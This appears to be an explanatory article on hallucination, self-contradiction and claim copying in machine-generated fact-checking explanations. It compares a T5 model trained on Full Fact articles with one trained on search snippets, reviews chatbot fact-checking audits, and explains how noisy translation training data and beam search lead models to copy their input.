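# Hallucination and self-contradiction in explanations generated from clean and noisy evidence

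## What a generated explanation is and how it can fail

A generated explanation is a text that a language model writes to justify a verdict on a claim or an answer to a question. Automated fact-checking needs explanations because a label of "true" or "false" alone gives readers no reason to accept it. Search and question-answering systems also produce them, including systems for medicine and law. Along with the claim or question, the model usually receives evidence in the form of documents or passages that a person chose or a search engine returned. Clean evidence is relevant, sufficient and free of conflict, like a complete fact-checking article. Noisy evidence is partly irrelevant, incomplete, misleading or conflicting, as search-result snippets often are.

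Some generated explanations contain invented details. Others contradict themselves or only repeat the claim. Poor evidence is a likely cause, but models also make mistakes when their input contains a good article.

### From evidence to text

In this example about an invented town, the claim is "Eastmere council has closed half of its public libraries since 2015." The evidence is a short article: "Eastmere had twelve public libraries in 2015. The council closed three of them in 2017 to save money. The other nine have stayed open throughout." An adequate explanation would be: "False. The council closed three of Eastmere's twelve libraries, which is a quarter."

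A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, receives the claim and evidence as a single string. *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers* (Feher, Khered and colleagues, 2024) uses a string made up of the word "summarize:", the claim, a line break and the evidence. Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the explanation begins with it. A decoding rule picks one, perhaps "False". The network adds "False" to its input and computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the rule picks a marker that ends the text. If the evidence says that the council closed three libraries, the network should make "three" far more probable than "four" after "The council closed". But the procedure doesn't guarantee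 this, and no step compares the finished sentence with the evidence.

Running a model with and without the evidence shows how much the evidence affects the next token. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, express the difference between the two sets of probabilities as a number from 0 to 1. A number near 0 means the model would have continued in much the same way without the evidence, using its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state unaided. In their example, the supplied text is about Paris 2024, while parametric knowledge favours the token "Tokyo".

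The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a network on very large amounts of general text, and may then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of one task. For explanations, each example is a pair: an input with a claim and its evidence, and a target, usually an explanation that a journalist wrote. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible:

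$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, S; \theta)$$

S is the input and y_i is the i-th token of the target. The sum weights all target tokens equally, so a number that the journalist took from the evidence counts as much as one that came from a phone call.

Many systems are not fine-tuned for the task and instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a query and adds them to the model's input before it writes. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of a kind common in industry. It splits documents into chunks, finds the chunks most similar to the query, reorders them with a second model and passes the best to the model that writes the answer. These steps can turn a good document into poor evidence. One test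 question asked which platform a holiday company had introduced in April 2019. The document contained the answer, an online booking platform, but the pipeline had split the text right after that sentence, and the system responded that the platform was not specified.

### Where noise enters

Noise can occur in a model's training pairs or in the documents it receives when it writes an explanation. A training pair is noisy when, for instance, the target contains facts that the paired evidence lacks. Training noise changes the model's parameters, so it can affect everything the model writes afterwards, even from clean evidence. Input noise affects only the explanation written from that input. An experiment that replaces articles with snippets in both training and testing cannot separate the two effects.

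Researchers sort noisy evidence in different ways and under different names. Four kinds matter most, and the Eastmere claim can illustrate each.

Irrelevant evidence, such as a notice that the Eastmere swimming pool reopens on Monday, has no bearing on the claim. Unhelpful text in the input is often called a distractor. A distractor that closely resembles useful evidence, such as a report on library closures in the next town, is called a hard negative.

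Incomplete evidence is on topic but lacks something the verdict needs. The snippet "The council closed three libraries in 2017" doesn't show whether three is half. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) uses the rather confusing name "supportive noise" for highly relevant documents that don't contain the answer. *NOVA* (2026) classes them as "relevant noise" and subdivides them by whether they share people and things, a relationship, or just a theme with the question.

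Misleading evidence favours the wrong verdict, and it can do so without a false sentence, as in "Padlocks on library doors across Eastmere as cuts bite." *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which presents a fact-checking dataset, uses "misleading" for documents that distort through selective framing, omission or bias and may still be partly true. A document that is simply wrong ("The council closed six of its twelve libraries") is usually called counterfactual. *RbFT* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced retrieved documents at random with defective ones. The counterfactual documents did the most harm, although milder noise was disruptive too.

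Conflicting evidence consists of documents that cannot all be right, such as one article that reports three closures and another that reports six. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes sources that disagree because one is outdated or false from sources that express different opinions. A good answer picks the correct source in the first case, but picking one in the second case would hide a real disagreement. A conflict between a document and the model's parametric knowledge is a separate problem that can arise with a single document.

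### Five failures

All five faulty explanations below go with the clean Eastmere article.

| Failure | Definition | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content that the supplied evidence does not support, whether or not it is true | "False. The council closed three of the twelve libraries, and a petition saved the rest." |
| Evidence contradiction | A statement that conflicts with the supplied evidence | "False. The council closed four of the twelve libraries." |
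| Self-contradiction | Two statements in one text that cannot both be true | "False. The council closed three libraries in 2017. All twelve have stayed open since 2015." |
| Input copying | Repetition of the claim or evidence in place of an explanation | "It is false that Eastmere council has closed half of its public libraries since 2015." |
| Omission | Absence of a fact that an adequate explanation needs | "False. The council closed some libraries in 2017 to save money." |

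The categories overlap. Evidence that conflicts with a statement does not support it, so an evidence contradiction is strictly a kind of hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats it that way, dividing hallucinations into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Studies often still count contradictions separately from other hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and labels each one entailed, contradicted or baseless. In its example of an answer about a free trial, the claim that "verification is not required" is contradicted because the policy in the input requires identity checks. The promise of priority email support is baseless because the policy does not mention it.

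Whether a self-contradiction involves a hallucination depends on the evidence. If the evidence is consistent, it cannot support both halves of a contradiction, so at least one half is also a hallucination. When the evidence conflicts, a model can take "three closures" from one article and "six closures" from another, producing a text that cannot be true as a whole even though every sentence has a source. A checker that looks up sentences one at a time would pass it. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that long answers are prone to self-contradiction even without conflicting sources. In one of its examples, the text first names Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA and a few sentences later names Stern, a predecessor, in the same role.

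The copying and omission examples contain nothing false, and a count of unsupported statements would rate both as perfect. To catch omissions, an evaluator has to list the necessary facts and then measure completeness, the share of those facts that the text contains. The omission example in the table leaves out both numbers that the verdict depends on. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat incomplete answers as a separate problem from hallucination. Their example is a reply about changing a tyre that gives only two of the four promised steps.

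### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the evidence supplied, while factuality is agreement with real-world facts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and Ji and colleagues adopted it.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful to its input. The input contains the sentence "Google was founded in 2001", and the model gives the year as 1998. If the model had answered 2001, it would have been faithful to the input but wrong. Similarly, if the Eastmere article is wrong and the council really closed six libraries, the adequate explanation above is faithful but false, and the error comes entirely from the evidence. The petition may well have taken place, in which case the hallucination in the table is true. A model that closely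 follows misleading evidence will score well on faithfulness and badly on factuality, so two studies of the same output can reach opposite conclusions depending on which they measure.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found no consensus on what "hallucination" means. Early work on text generation used the term for content unfaithful to a given source, and later work extended it to factual errors, failures to follow instructions and faulty logic. Kim, Gal and colleagues want to restrict it to confident incorrect answers, but only 35% of the papers they audited use it that way. The meanings of its subtypes have also shifted. *HalluLens* (2025) defines an "extrinsic" hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data, which differs from the test Ji and colleagues apply.

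The older, source-based sense of hallucination is more useful for explanations, because anyone with the evidence can check an explanation against it. Yu and colleagues also illustrate a practical reason with the example of a customer who asks what a subscription includes. The answer should come from the company's current policy document, because plans differ and change, and what a model learned about them in training may be out of date.

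### Why unsupported targets teach a model to invent

The standard account of hallucination in the early 2020s starts with the source-target pairs used to train models. Ji and colleagues name the main data-related cause as "source-reference divergence", where the target contains information that its source lacks. Their example is WIKIBIO, a dataset for training models to write short biographies. Each source is the fact box of a Wikipedia article, and its target is the article's first sentence. In 62% of these pairs, the sentence contains information missing from the box.

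Fine-tuning on pairs with this mismatch teaches the model to add details that its input does not support. Suppose a target names a birthplace and the box has none. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of the birthplace token, but the model cannot derive the right town from its input, so it can only learn to make plausible towns more probable at that point in the sentence. After many such pairs, it will supply a birthplace where the box gives none. A fact-check paired with a thin snippet should have the same effect, because the journalist's explanation draws on an investigation that the snippet does not contain.

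Ji and colleagues thought divergence between sources and targets was not the only cause, citing an experiment in which models hallucinated even though the two hardly diverged. Another cause they list is exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each token after a correct beginning, but in use it continues its own text, so an early error can lead to others. Models can also hallucinate because they rely on knowledge stored in their parameters over the supplied source.

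Surveys of large language models have since focused more on other causes. Zhang and colleagues emphasise missing or false knowledge from pretraining, overconfidence, sampling, and "snowballing", where a model builds on its own early error. They also blame later training on answers whose facts the model never learned, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call capability misalignment. This last cause resembles the older account. In both, the model is trained to produce text it has no basis for, because the facts are missing from the source document in the older account and from the model's own knowledge in the newer one. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, still list mismatched reference summaries among the causes.

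Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) qualify this account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by proving that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text. They turn a language model into a classifier that sorts valid statements from errors, and show that the model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some correction terms. The classifier cannot reliably judge facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not fix this because most tests award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". Both this paper and the survey by Zhang and colleagues focus on factuality, though. Neither shows how often a model departs from an article in its input, so neither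 replaces the account of unsupported targets for that case.

That account explains invention well, but it is much less clear why mismatched targets would lead a model to copy the claim or contradict itself. Feher and colleagues nevertheless call both faults typical of models trained on noisy data, citing the 2022 survey. Lamba and colleagues suggest that conflicting training dialogues produce self-contradictory replies, which would be a different mechanism. Only experiments can show which failures noisy evidence causes and which also occur with clean evidence.

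## One model trained on Full Fact articles and on Google snippets

In a paper from October 2024, Feher and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on claims paired with complete fact-checking articles, and another copy on the same claims paired with Google snippets. The snippet model's explanations were much less similar to what journalists had written than the article model's were, and some of them contradicted themselves or repeated the claim. But the article model also made mistakes, and the articles had an advantage besides having less noise, since each was itself the fact-check of the claim.

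### The claims, the articles and the snippets

The dataset contains 14,121 claims, each with an article and a short explanation. They come from the BBC, the American site FactCheck.org and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The BBC and Full Fact attach a written verdict of a sentence or more to each claim, and Feher and colleagues used this as the target explanation. FactCheck.org has no such text, so they used the article's headline, though they acknowledge that headlines are not always precise explanations. They trained on 11,296 examples and kept 2,825 for testing.

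For the Full Fact claims, they also collected the top ten Google results and left out Full Fact's own article. This version used as evidence only the snippets, the line or two of text that Google shows with each result. The claim and the target stayed the same.

The model was T5-base, a mid-sized transformer from a family that handles every language task by converting one text into another. Fine-tuning made three passes over the training pairs, using the input format and objective given in the previous section. The input limit was 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, and anything beyond it was cut off. The output limit was 128 tokens.

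### What ROUGE counts

Feher and colleagues scored the explanations with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words a generated text shares with a reference text. Here the reference is the journalist's explanation. For ROUGE-1, let m be the number of shared words, g the length of the generated text and r the length of the reference. Precision P is m/g and recall R is m/r. The usual score is their harmonic mean:

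$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{g+r}$$

Papers often multiply it by 100, so that 0.3548 becomes 35.48.

One claim in the dataset is that Wisconsin's assembly voted to withdraw its ten electors for Joe Biden. T5-base generated "False. Wisconsin assembly did not vote to withdraw its electors for Biden". The reference is "False. Wisconsin did not vote to withdraw its US presidential electors". The generated text has 12 words, the reference has 11, and they share nine, so ROUGE-1 is 18/23, or about 0.78.

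Deleting "not" from the generated text makes it contradict itself by rejecting the claim and then affirming it. The edited text has 11 words, eight of which are in the reference, so it scores 16/22, or about 0.73. A correct paraphrase, "False. Wisconsin assembly never voted to withdraw its electors for Biden", shares only six words with the reference and scores lower, at about 0.55.

ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words. Deleting "not" breaks up two matching pairs, so ROUGE-2 falls more than ROUGE-1 does, from 0.57 to 0.40. But the correct paraphrase gets only 0.30. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In this example it gives the same values as ROUGE-1 for the original sentence and for the one without "not".

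A large difference in average ROUGE is still informative, because explanations that lack the names, numbers and reasons in the references will score lower than explanations that have them. But readers can't tell from the average whether a model left those details out, replaced them with invented ones or contradicted itself.

### Scores with articles and with snippets

| Model | Claims | Evidence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
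|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Full Fact | Articles | 35.48 | 16.01 | 28.38 |
| T5-base | Full Fact | Snippets | 25.23 | 7.39 | 21.44 |
| T5-base | Full Fact | Snippets expanded by exact match | 25.64 | 7.53 | 20.03 |
| T5-base | All three sources | Articles | 41.55 | 20.97 | 35.99 |
| LED-base | All three sources | Articles, up to 2,048 tokens | 46.45 | 26.01 | 40.91 |
| T5-large | All three sources | Articles | 47.77 | 27.01 | 42.08 |

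Replacing articles with snippets lowered ROUGE-1 by about ten points and cut ROUGE-2 by more than half. Some of the drop is probably due to length. In the published examples, the snippet model's explanations are mostly much shorter than the references, and a short text has low recall even when every word in it is right.

Feher and colleagues then tried to improve the snippets by adding text from the web pages behind them. In one version, they added a paragraph only if it contained the snippet word for word. In others, they added paragraphs whose wording was similar enough to the snippet's to meet a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. None of this helped much. ROUGE-1 stayed between 25.04 and 25.64, and ROUGE-L dropped from 21.44 to 20.03 or below.

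They concluded that the snippets might not contain enough information. If so, the paragraphs around them did not supply it either. Google chooses snippets for their match with the query, so the surrounding paragraph is likely to be on topic but may only repeat the claim. The journalist's explanation often depends on one figure or on a judgement about several sources. Full Fact's article was the page most certain to contain this information, but it was deliberately excluded from the search results. Paragraphs from several pages could also exceed the 1,024-token limit, in which case the model would have received only some of the added text.

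Although the scores were nearly identical, the explanations differed greatly in content. For the same claim, a model trained with one way of expanding the snippets might begin "False" while another began "True". Feher and colleagues sensibly concluded that ROUGE alone is not enough to evaluate explanations.

In the rows for all three sources, scores depended substantially on the model. LED-base, a transformer designed for long inputs, beat T5-base by almost five points. Feher and colleagues attribute this to LED-base's 2,048-token limit, which let it use more of each article. LED also differs from T5 in its architecture, so the comparison does not prove that the limit was responsible. If it was, T5-base often received an incomplete article, and some of the supposedly clean evidence was noisy. T5-large had the same 1,024-token limit as T5-base but did best, with a small, statistically significant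 lead over LED-base. The published snippet scores are all for T5-base, so they don't show whether a stronger model would have made better use of the snippets.

Feher and colleagues also compare the two T5-base models trained on articles. The one trained on all the claims scored 41.55, and the one trained on only the Full Fact claims scored 35.48. They attribute the drop to the smaller, less diverse dataset. The difference in target texts may also have contributed. The full dataset includes headlines, which tend to restate the claim and so are easy to match word for word. If the researchers tested each model on claims from its own dataset, as seems likely, the Full Fact model had a harder test.

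### The published explanations

The paper prints four Full Fact claims with an explanation from each model and highlights examples of self-contradiction, input copying and missing detail.

The first claim is that Britain is the third largest military power in the world. The snippet model generated "This is based on military spending, not military spending", which contradicts itself, although six of its nine words also occur in the reference. The article model generated a coherent explanation, that the UK has the sixth largest defence budget according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies. But it omits the reference's main point, which is that the claim came from a think tank that ranked the UK third for "military might" on a mix of criteria, and that others rank it slightly lower.

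The second claim is that the antibiotic neomycin sulphate is in vaccines and can lead to epilepsy, brain damage and allergic reactions. The article model did worse here. Its explanation begins "This isn't in any UK vaccines" and continues "It's in many vaccines". These statements are consistent only if the "many vaccines" are all foreign, which nothing in the explanation suggests. It then denies that there is evidence for any of the three harms, but according to the reference, trace amounts may end up in certain vaccines and could cause a reaction in people allergic to neomycin. The snippet model wrote only that neomycin is in some vaccines but not in all, which agrees with the reference but omits the harms.

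Both models got the verdict wrong on the third claim, that only 138,000 immigrants spoke no English at the last census. The reference calls this "not quite correct", because 138,000 was the total for everyone in the UK and 118,000 of them were born abroad. The snippet model's entire explanation was "Correct." The article model also began with "Correct" but then gave the figure of 118,000 for people born outside the UK, which contradicts that verdict.

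For the fourth claim, the snippet model generated "This is not true. Lockdowns will end when healthy people stop getting tested." The second sentence copies the claim word for word, so it contradicts the first. The article model's explanation covered the rates of infection without symptoms and of false positives, but not whether less testing would end lockdowns. By the formula above, the self-contradictory explanation scores about 0.27 on ROUGE-1 and the irrelevant one about 0.25, so ROUGE-1 is no guide to self-contradiction.

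None of the four snippet explanations contains an invented name or number. They are mostly short and vague, and don't show the model adding plausible details, as the previous section predicted it would after training on unsupported targets. But four examples chosen for their faults can't establish how often the model invented details elsewhere.

The paper also prints five randomly selected explanations from the T5-base model trained on articles from all three sources. Feher and colleagues consider them sensible on the whole, with some missing details. These omissions can be serious. One claim was that Test and Trace, the British Covid-19 programme, tested 330,000 people a day. The model's explanation rejected the claim but gave only a weekly figure, 366,397 people newly tested in the week to 22 July. The reference gives the real figure as around 52,000 a day in England, which is 366,397 divided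 by seven. A reader who misses the word "week" in the model's explanation may well conclude that the claim was true, because 366,397 is larger than 330,000.

Another claim concerned a warning about *E. coli* on romaine lettuce in Ontario. According to the reference explanation, a false article reported an outbreak. The model wrote that the article "falsely warns against romaine lettuce recalls", which omits *E. coli* and nearly reverses the hoax, since a warning against recalls would be a reason to keep the lettuce on sale. A third explanation, about a video of supposedly recent violence in the Nigerian town of Orlu, states that the video shows unrest in the country's southeast, "not recent violence", so the reader has to work out that it is old.

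The remaining two explanations are the one about Wisconsin and one about a tweet in which Donald Trump supposedly congratulated Ethiopia's prime minister on the Nobel Peace Prize. Both are examples of input copying, since they restate the claim with "did not" added and give no reason. The journalists' headlines do the same, so a model that learned perfectly from those targets would still copy the claim, however clean its evidence. But this does not explain the copied lockdown claim, because the snippet model was trained only on Full Fact's explanations.

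### What the ten-point gap measures

The article in this experiment is a journalist's finished investigation of the input claim and states the verdict. The article model had to find that conclusion and shorten it, while the snippet model had to reach a conclusion from ten fragments, some of which may have come from pages that supported the claim. The snippet model's task would be harder even if every snippet were accurate and relevant. The article also comes from the organisation that wrote the target, so reusing its wording tends to raise ROUGE. To measure the effect of noise, an experimenter would want a third kind of evidence, such as the statistics and documents the journalist consulted, without the journalist's conclusion.

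The same problem affects an experiment with larger language models, described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Researchers built a database of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and gave the models the most relevant summaries along with each claim. The best setup reached a macro F1 of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each verdict category, then averages across categories. The researchers concluded that lack of the right information limits these models more than their reasoning does. But a summary of a fact-check normally includes its verdict, so the test mainly shows that models can pick out the right summary and report its verdict. That is useful when someone has already checked the claim, but it is weak evidence of how well a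 model would reason from sources that don't state the answer.

Another difficulty is that Feher and colleagues changed the training and test evidence together. They report ROUGE-1 scores for two of the four combinations that a full design would have.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on articles | Tested on snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 35.48 | Not reported |
| Snippets | Not reported | 25.23 |

Testing the article-trained model on snippets would show the effect of noisy input alone. If that model also wrote that a ranking was based on "military spending, not military spending", noisy input would be enough to cause such failures. Testing the snippet-trained model on articles would show the effect of noisy training data alone. If that model still copied the lockdown claim when given a complete article, its training would be the cause.

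Training noise could plausibly cause this. When the snippets don't contain the journalist's reasons, fine-tuning can still teach the model the parts of an explanation that are predictable without them, such as stock openings like "This is not true" and words from the claim, which target explanations often reuse. The lockdown explanation consists of these two parts. But a model trained on articles might do something similar when its input contains no conclusion to shorten, and the published results don't show which account is correct.

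The paper also gives no count of self-contradictions or copied claims for either model. Its human raters, and the classifiers trained on their answers, might have provided one, but Feher and colleagues gave the raters only explanations written from full articles because the snippet models' explanations were so poor. Their claim that noisy evidence leads to copying and self-contradiction therefore rests on a handful of examples, and the article model's neomycin and census explanations have much the same faults. The experiment does show that T5-base wrote explanations much less like a journalist's when it was trained and tested on snippets than when it used full articles.

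### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

T5 is small and old by 2026 standards, and current chatbots search the web for their own evidence. Full Fact (2026) tested some of these chatbots in a way that resembles the comparison of snippets and articles. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards, its staff asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, and chatbots gave false information both before and after the fact-checks appeared.

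Before a fact-check is published, good evidence may not exist in a convenient form. Full Fact investigated a series of videos, styled as news reports, which falsely claimed that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from Britain. News outlets seldom report that something has not happened, so a search on the day such videos appear is likely to find the videos and posts sharing them, but little that denies them. Once Full Fact publishes its article, a search can also find a page that addresses the claim directly.

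Some of the chatbots' errors follow misleading evidence. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes footage posted on X with a caption that placed the fire in Tel Aviv. Grok told users that it showed a building there, which was faithful to the caption but factually wrong. Grok also insisted that a genuine photo of the fire was made with AI, an error that the video's caption does not explain.

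Grok made another false statement about the lease of Number 10 North, a government office in Manchester. People had shared images of a council decision notice as proof that the lease predated Andy Burnham's election to Parliament. Manchester City Council told Full Fact that the notice concerned a different part of the same building. The notice is a good example of a hard negative because it is a real document with the right address but is about different offices.

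Other errors have little to do with the quality of retrieved text. Most of the models accepted a picture of a broken window in a Ryanair cabin as real, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* identifies it as AI-generated. Judging a picture is a different skill from evaluating documents, so such mistakes make the total of 39 harder to compare with the faults of a text-only model such as T5.

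The before-and-after design has an advantage over the T5 experiment because publishing an article does not retrain a chatbot. Unless the company updates the model in the meantime, the article can affect the chatbot's answers only through the evidence the chatbot finds. An error before publication shows that a chatbot will accept or repeat a false claim when it could have answered that it found no confirmation. If the chatbot makes an error after publication, having a clean article on the web was not enough to prevent it.

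It does not show that the chatbot erred with the article in its input, because its search may have returned other pages. In an audit of six commercial chatbots described by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, one question was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and it answered 10%. The audit counted this as an error, although the answer agreed with the evidence the chatbot had retrieved.

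Chatbot answers may also change by chance. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* found that Google's AI summaries changed between identical searches. If chatbots vary in the same way, a wrong answer on Monday and a right one on Wednesday may have nothing to do with an article published on Tuesday. Asking each question many times on both days would help, and Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* belongs to a benchmark that repeats its questions. Other outlets may also publish corrections between the two tests. Comparing claims whose fact-checks Full Fact had published with similar claims whose fact-checks it had held back would show how much of an improvement came from its article.

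The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and they concern claims that Full Fact had picked out as worth checking. Chatbots did better in another test from the same month, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, to put 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so in many cases corrections had had months to accumulate. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before its own correction existed. This difference in available evidence could account for some of the gap between the two results, though the choice of claims could too. NPR also collected the chatbots' citations,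 which makes it possible to check whether a wrong answer came from a bad source.

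## Copied sentences in translation training data

The snippet model in the T5 experiment copied a claim about lockdowns word for word. Its training data and test input were both noisy, so either could have caused the copying. Machine translation researchers have separated the two causes by adding known amounts of noise to training data and testing on clean sentences. They found that one kind of noise makes a network repeat its input, and the arithmetic behind this may also apply to explanations.

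### Noise added to a German–English corpus

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems to translate German into English. To a clean corpus of about 83 million tokens per language, they added noisy sentence pairs equal to 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of its size. At the 20% setting, one pair in six is noisy. For each setting, they trained a neural network and a statistical system, an older type that builds translations from a table of phrase pairs.

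BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100, and rises with the share of words and short word sequences a translation has in common with a human one. With clean training data, the neural system had a BLEU score of 27.2 and the statistical system 24.0. The table gives the changes from those scores.

| Added noise | Neural, 5% | Neural, 20% | Neural, 100% | Statistical, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
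| Misaligned pairs (the target translates another sentence) | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Source words in random order | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Target words in random order | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| French sources | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| French targets | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| English on both sides | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| German on both sides (untranslated targets) | −9.6 | −21.6 | −24.0 | −2.9 |
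| Segments of up to two words | −0.1 | −0.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Segments of up to five words | +0.6 | +0.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Raw text from a web crawl | +0.2 | −2.5 | −9.9 | +1.2 |

Most kinds of noise did little harm. Misaligned pairs are the closest match to the unsupported targets described earlier, since the source gives no basis for the target. Even adding as many of them as there were clean pairs lowered the neural system's score by only 1.9 points. Untranslated targets did the neural system severe damage. In the 20% setting, 60% of its outputs were identical to the German input, while the statistical system copied one sentence at most.

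The web crawl may have hurt translation quality in the same way. Khayrallah and Koehn checked 200 of its sentence pairs by hand and found 41% misaligned and 4% untranslated. Adding as much crawled text as clean text would therefore add untranslated pairs equal to about 4% of the clean corpus. That is close to the 5% setting, which hurt quality almost as much as the whole crawl did.

Pairs with English on both sides were nearly harmless, although they also teach copying. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, got a small benefit from similar pairs. They copied German sentences to the source side of an English–German corpus, and BLEU rose from 21.36 to 22.15 on one test. A network learns which output goes with which input, so an English–English pair has little influence on how it translates German. Copied targets are harmful when their sources look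 like the inputs the system will receive.

The French targets fit this pattern. At the highest setting, about half of all targets were French, but only 6.7% of the outputs were. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to a difference in subject matter, because the French pairs came from a different collection of texts than the test sentences. By contrast, they had made the untranslated pairs from the clean corpus.

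### Greedy search and beam search

Copies grew from one in six training pairs to 60% of outputs. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) traced much of this growth to the decoding rule, which chooses tokens using the network's probabilities. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps the k most probable beginnings, extends each by one token, keeps the best k results, and repeats this process before returning the finished sentence with the highest score. Greedy search is beam search with k = 1. A wider beam compares more candidates, so it usually finds a sentence with a higher probability under the network.

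Suppose that 10% of training targets are copies and that a translator has four equally good choices for every word. After the first word, each of the four translations has a probability of 22.5% and the copy has 10%, so beam search keeps the copy only if the beam size is at least five. At the second word, the four translations split into sixteen, each with a probability of 5.6%. The copy stays at about 10%, because a sentence that starts by repeating the source has only one likely continuation. The copy is now the most probable candidate, and its lead grows with every word.

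Ott and colleagues observed this in a real English–French network. The probability of the first token of a copy was about equal to the share of copies in the training data, and after three tokens the rest of the copy was almost certain.

In two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of training pairs were copies. A pair counted as a copy if the words common to both sides made up at least half of all its distinct words. The English–French system copied 2.6% of test sentences with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam of 20. In a controlled test on 270,000 English–German pairs without copies, randomly chosen targets were replaced with their sources. Replacing 1% of the targets lowered BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half at every beam width except greedy search.

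They also sampled outputs, drawing them at random according to the network's probabilities. The share of copies among these samples, including partial copies, matched the share in the training data. So the network had learned roughly the right frequency, and beam search made a rare output common. Khayrallah and Koehn suspected overfitting instead, because their network improved at first and then got worse as training continued. But they measured its progress with beam search, so the decline might partly reflect copies becoming easier for the search to find.

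### When the copy is the most probable output

A short calculation shows that better training would not solve the problem. Let e be the share of training targets that copy the source, and suppose that the other targets are spread evenly over N good outputs. A network that fits these data perfectly gives the copy a probability of e and each good output a probability of (1 − e)/N. The copy is the single most probable output when

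$$e > \frac{1-e}{N}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad N > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

For e = 1%, the threshold is 99. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, makes the same argument and gives a round figure of 100. In Khayrallah and Koehn's 20% setting, where e is one sixth, the threshold is 5. A perfect search would return a copy for any sentence with six or more equally likely translations, even though each input in the training data has a five-in-six chance of being paired with a proper translation.

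Real translations are not equally likely, so the relevant probability is that of the most likely one. If half of all translators would choose the same translation, the copy is more likely than that translation only when e exceeds one third. Short, formulaic sentences are therefore less prone to copying than long ones, in which every further choice of word divides the probability again. Even the short sentence "The President cut off the speaker" has 36 different French translations in one of the datasets that Ott and colleagues used.

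Two fixes follow from the calculation: lowering e and forbidding copies. Ott and colleagues tried both, removing low-quality training pairs and discarding any candidate translation that overlapped with the source by half or more. Together, these changes improved on the original system by 0.5 BLEU points and largely stopped wide beams from making translations worse.

### Many explanations for one claim

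A claim has even more acceptable explanations than a sentence has translations. An explanation of the Eastmere libraries claim could use any of four wordings of the verdict, three names for the council and four ways to express the proportion, and it could add the year, the reason or neither. These choices alone give 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 explanations, above the threshold of 99, and a writer could also choose other facts or a different order. If 1% of the training targets only restated the claim in a fixed form, that restatement could be the most probable output.

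The calculation also suggests why a model might copy more from snippets than from articles when the targets are the same. An article determines which figure and reason belong in the explanation, so only the wording is uncertain. Snippets often leave the facts uncertain too, so the model has to spread its probability over many more candidates, and N rises while e stays the same. The claim is in the input either way, so it is just as easy to copy.

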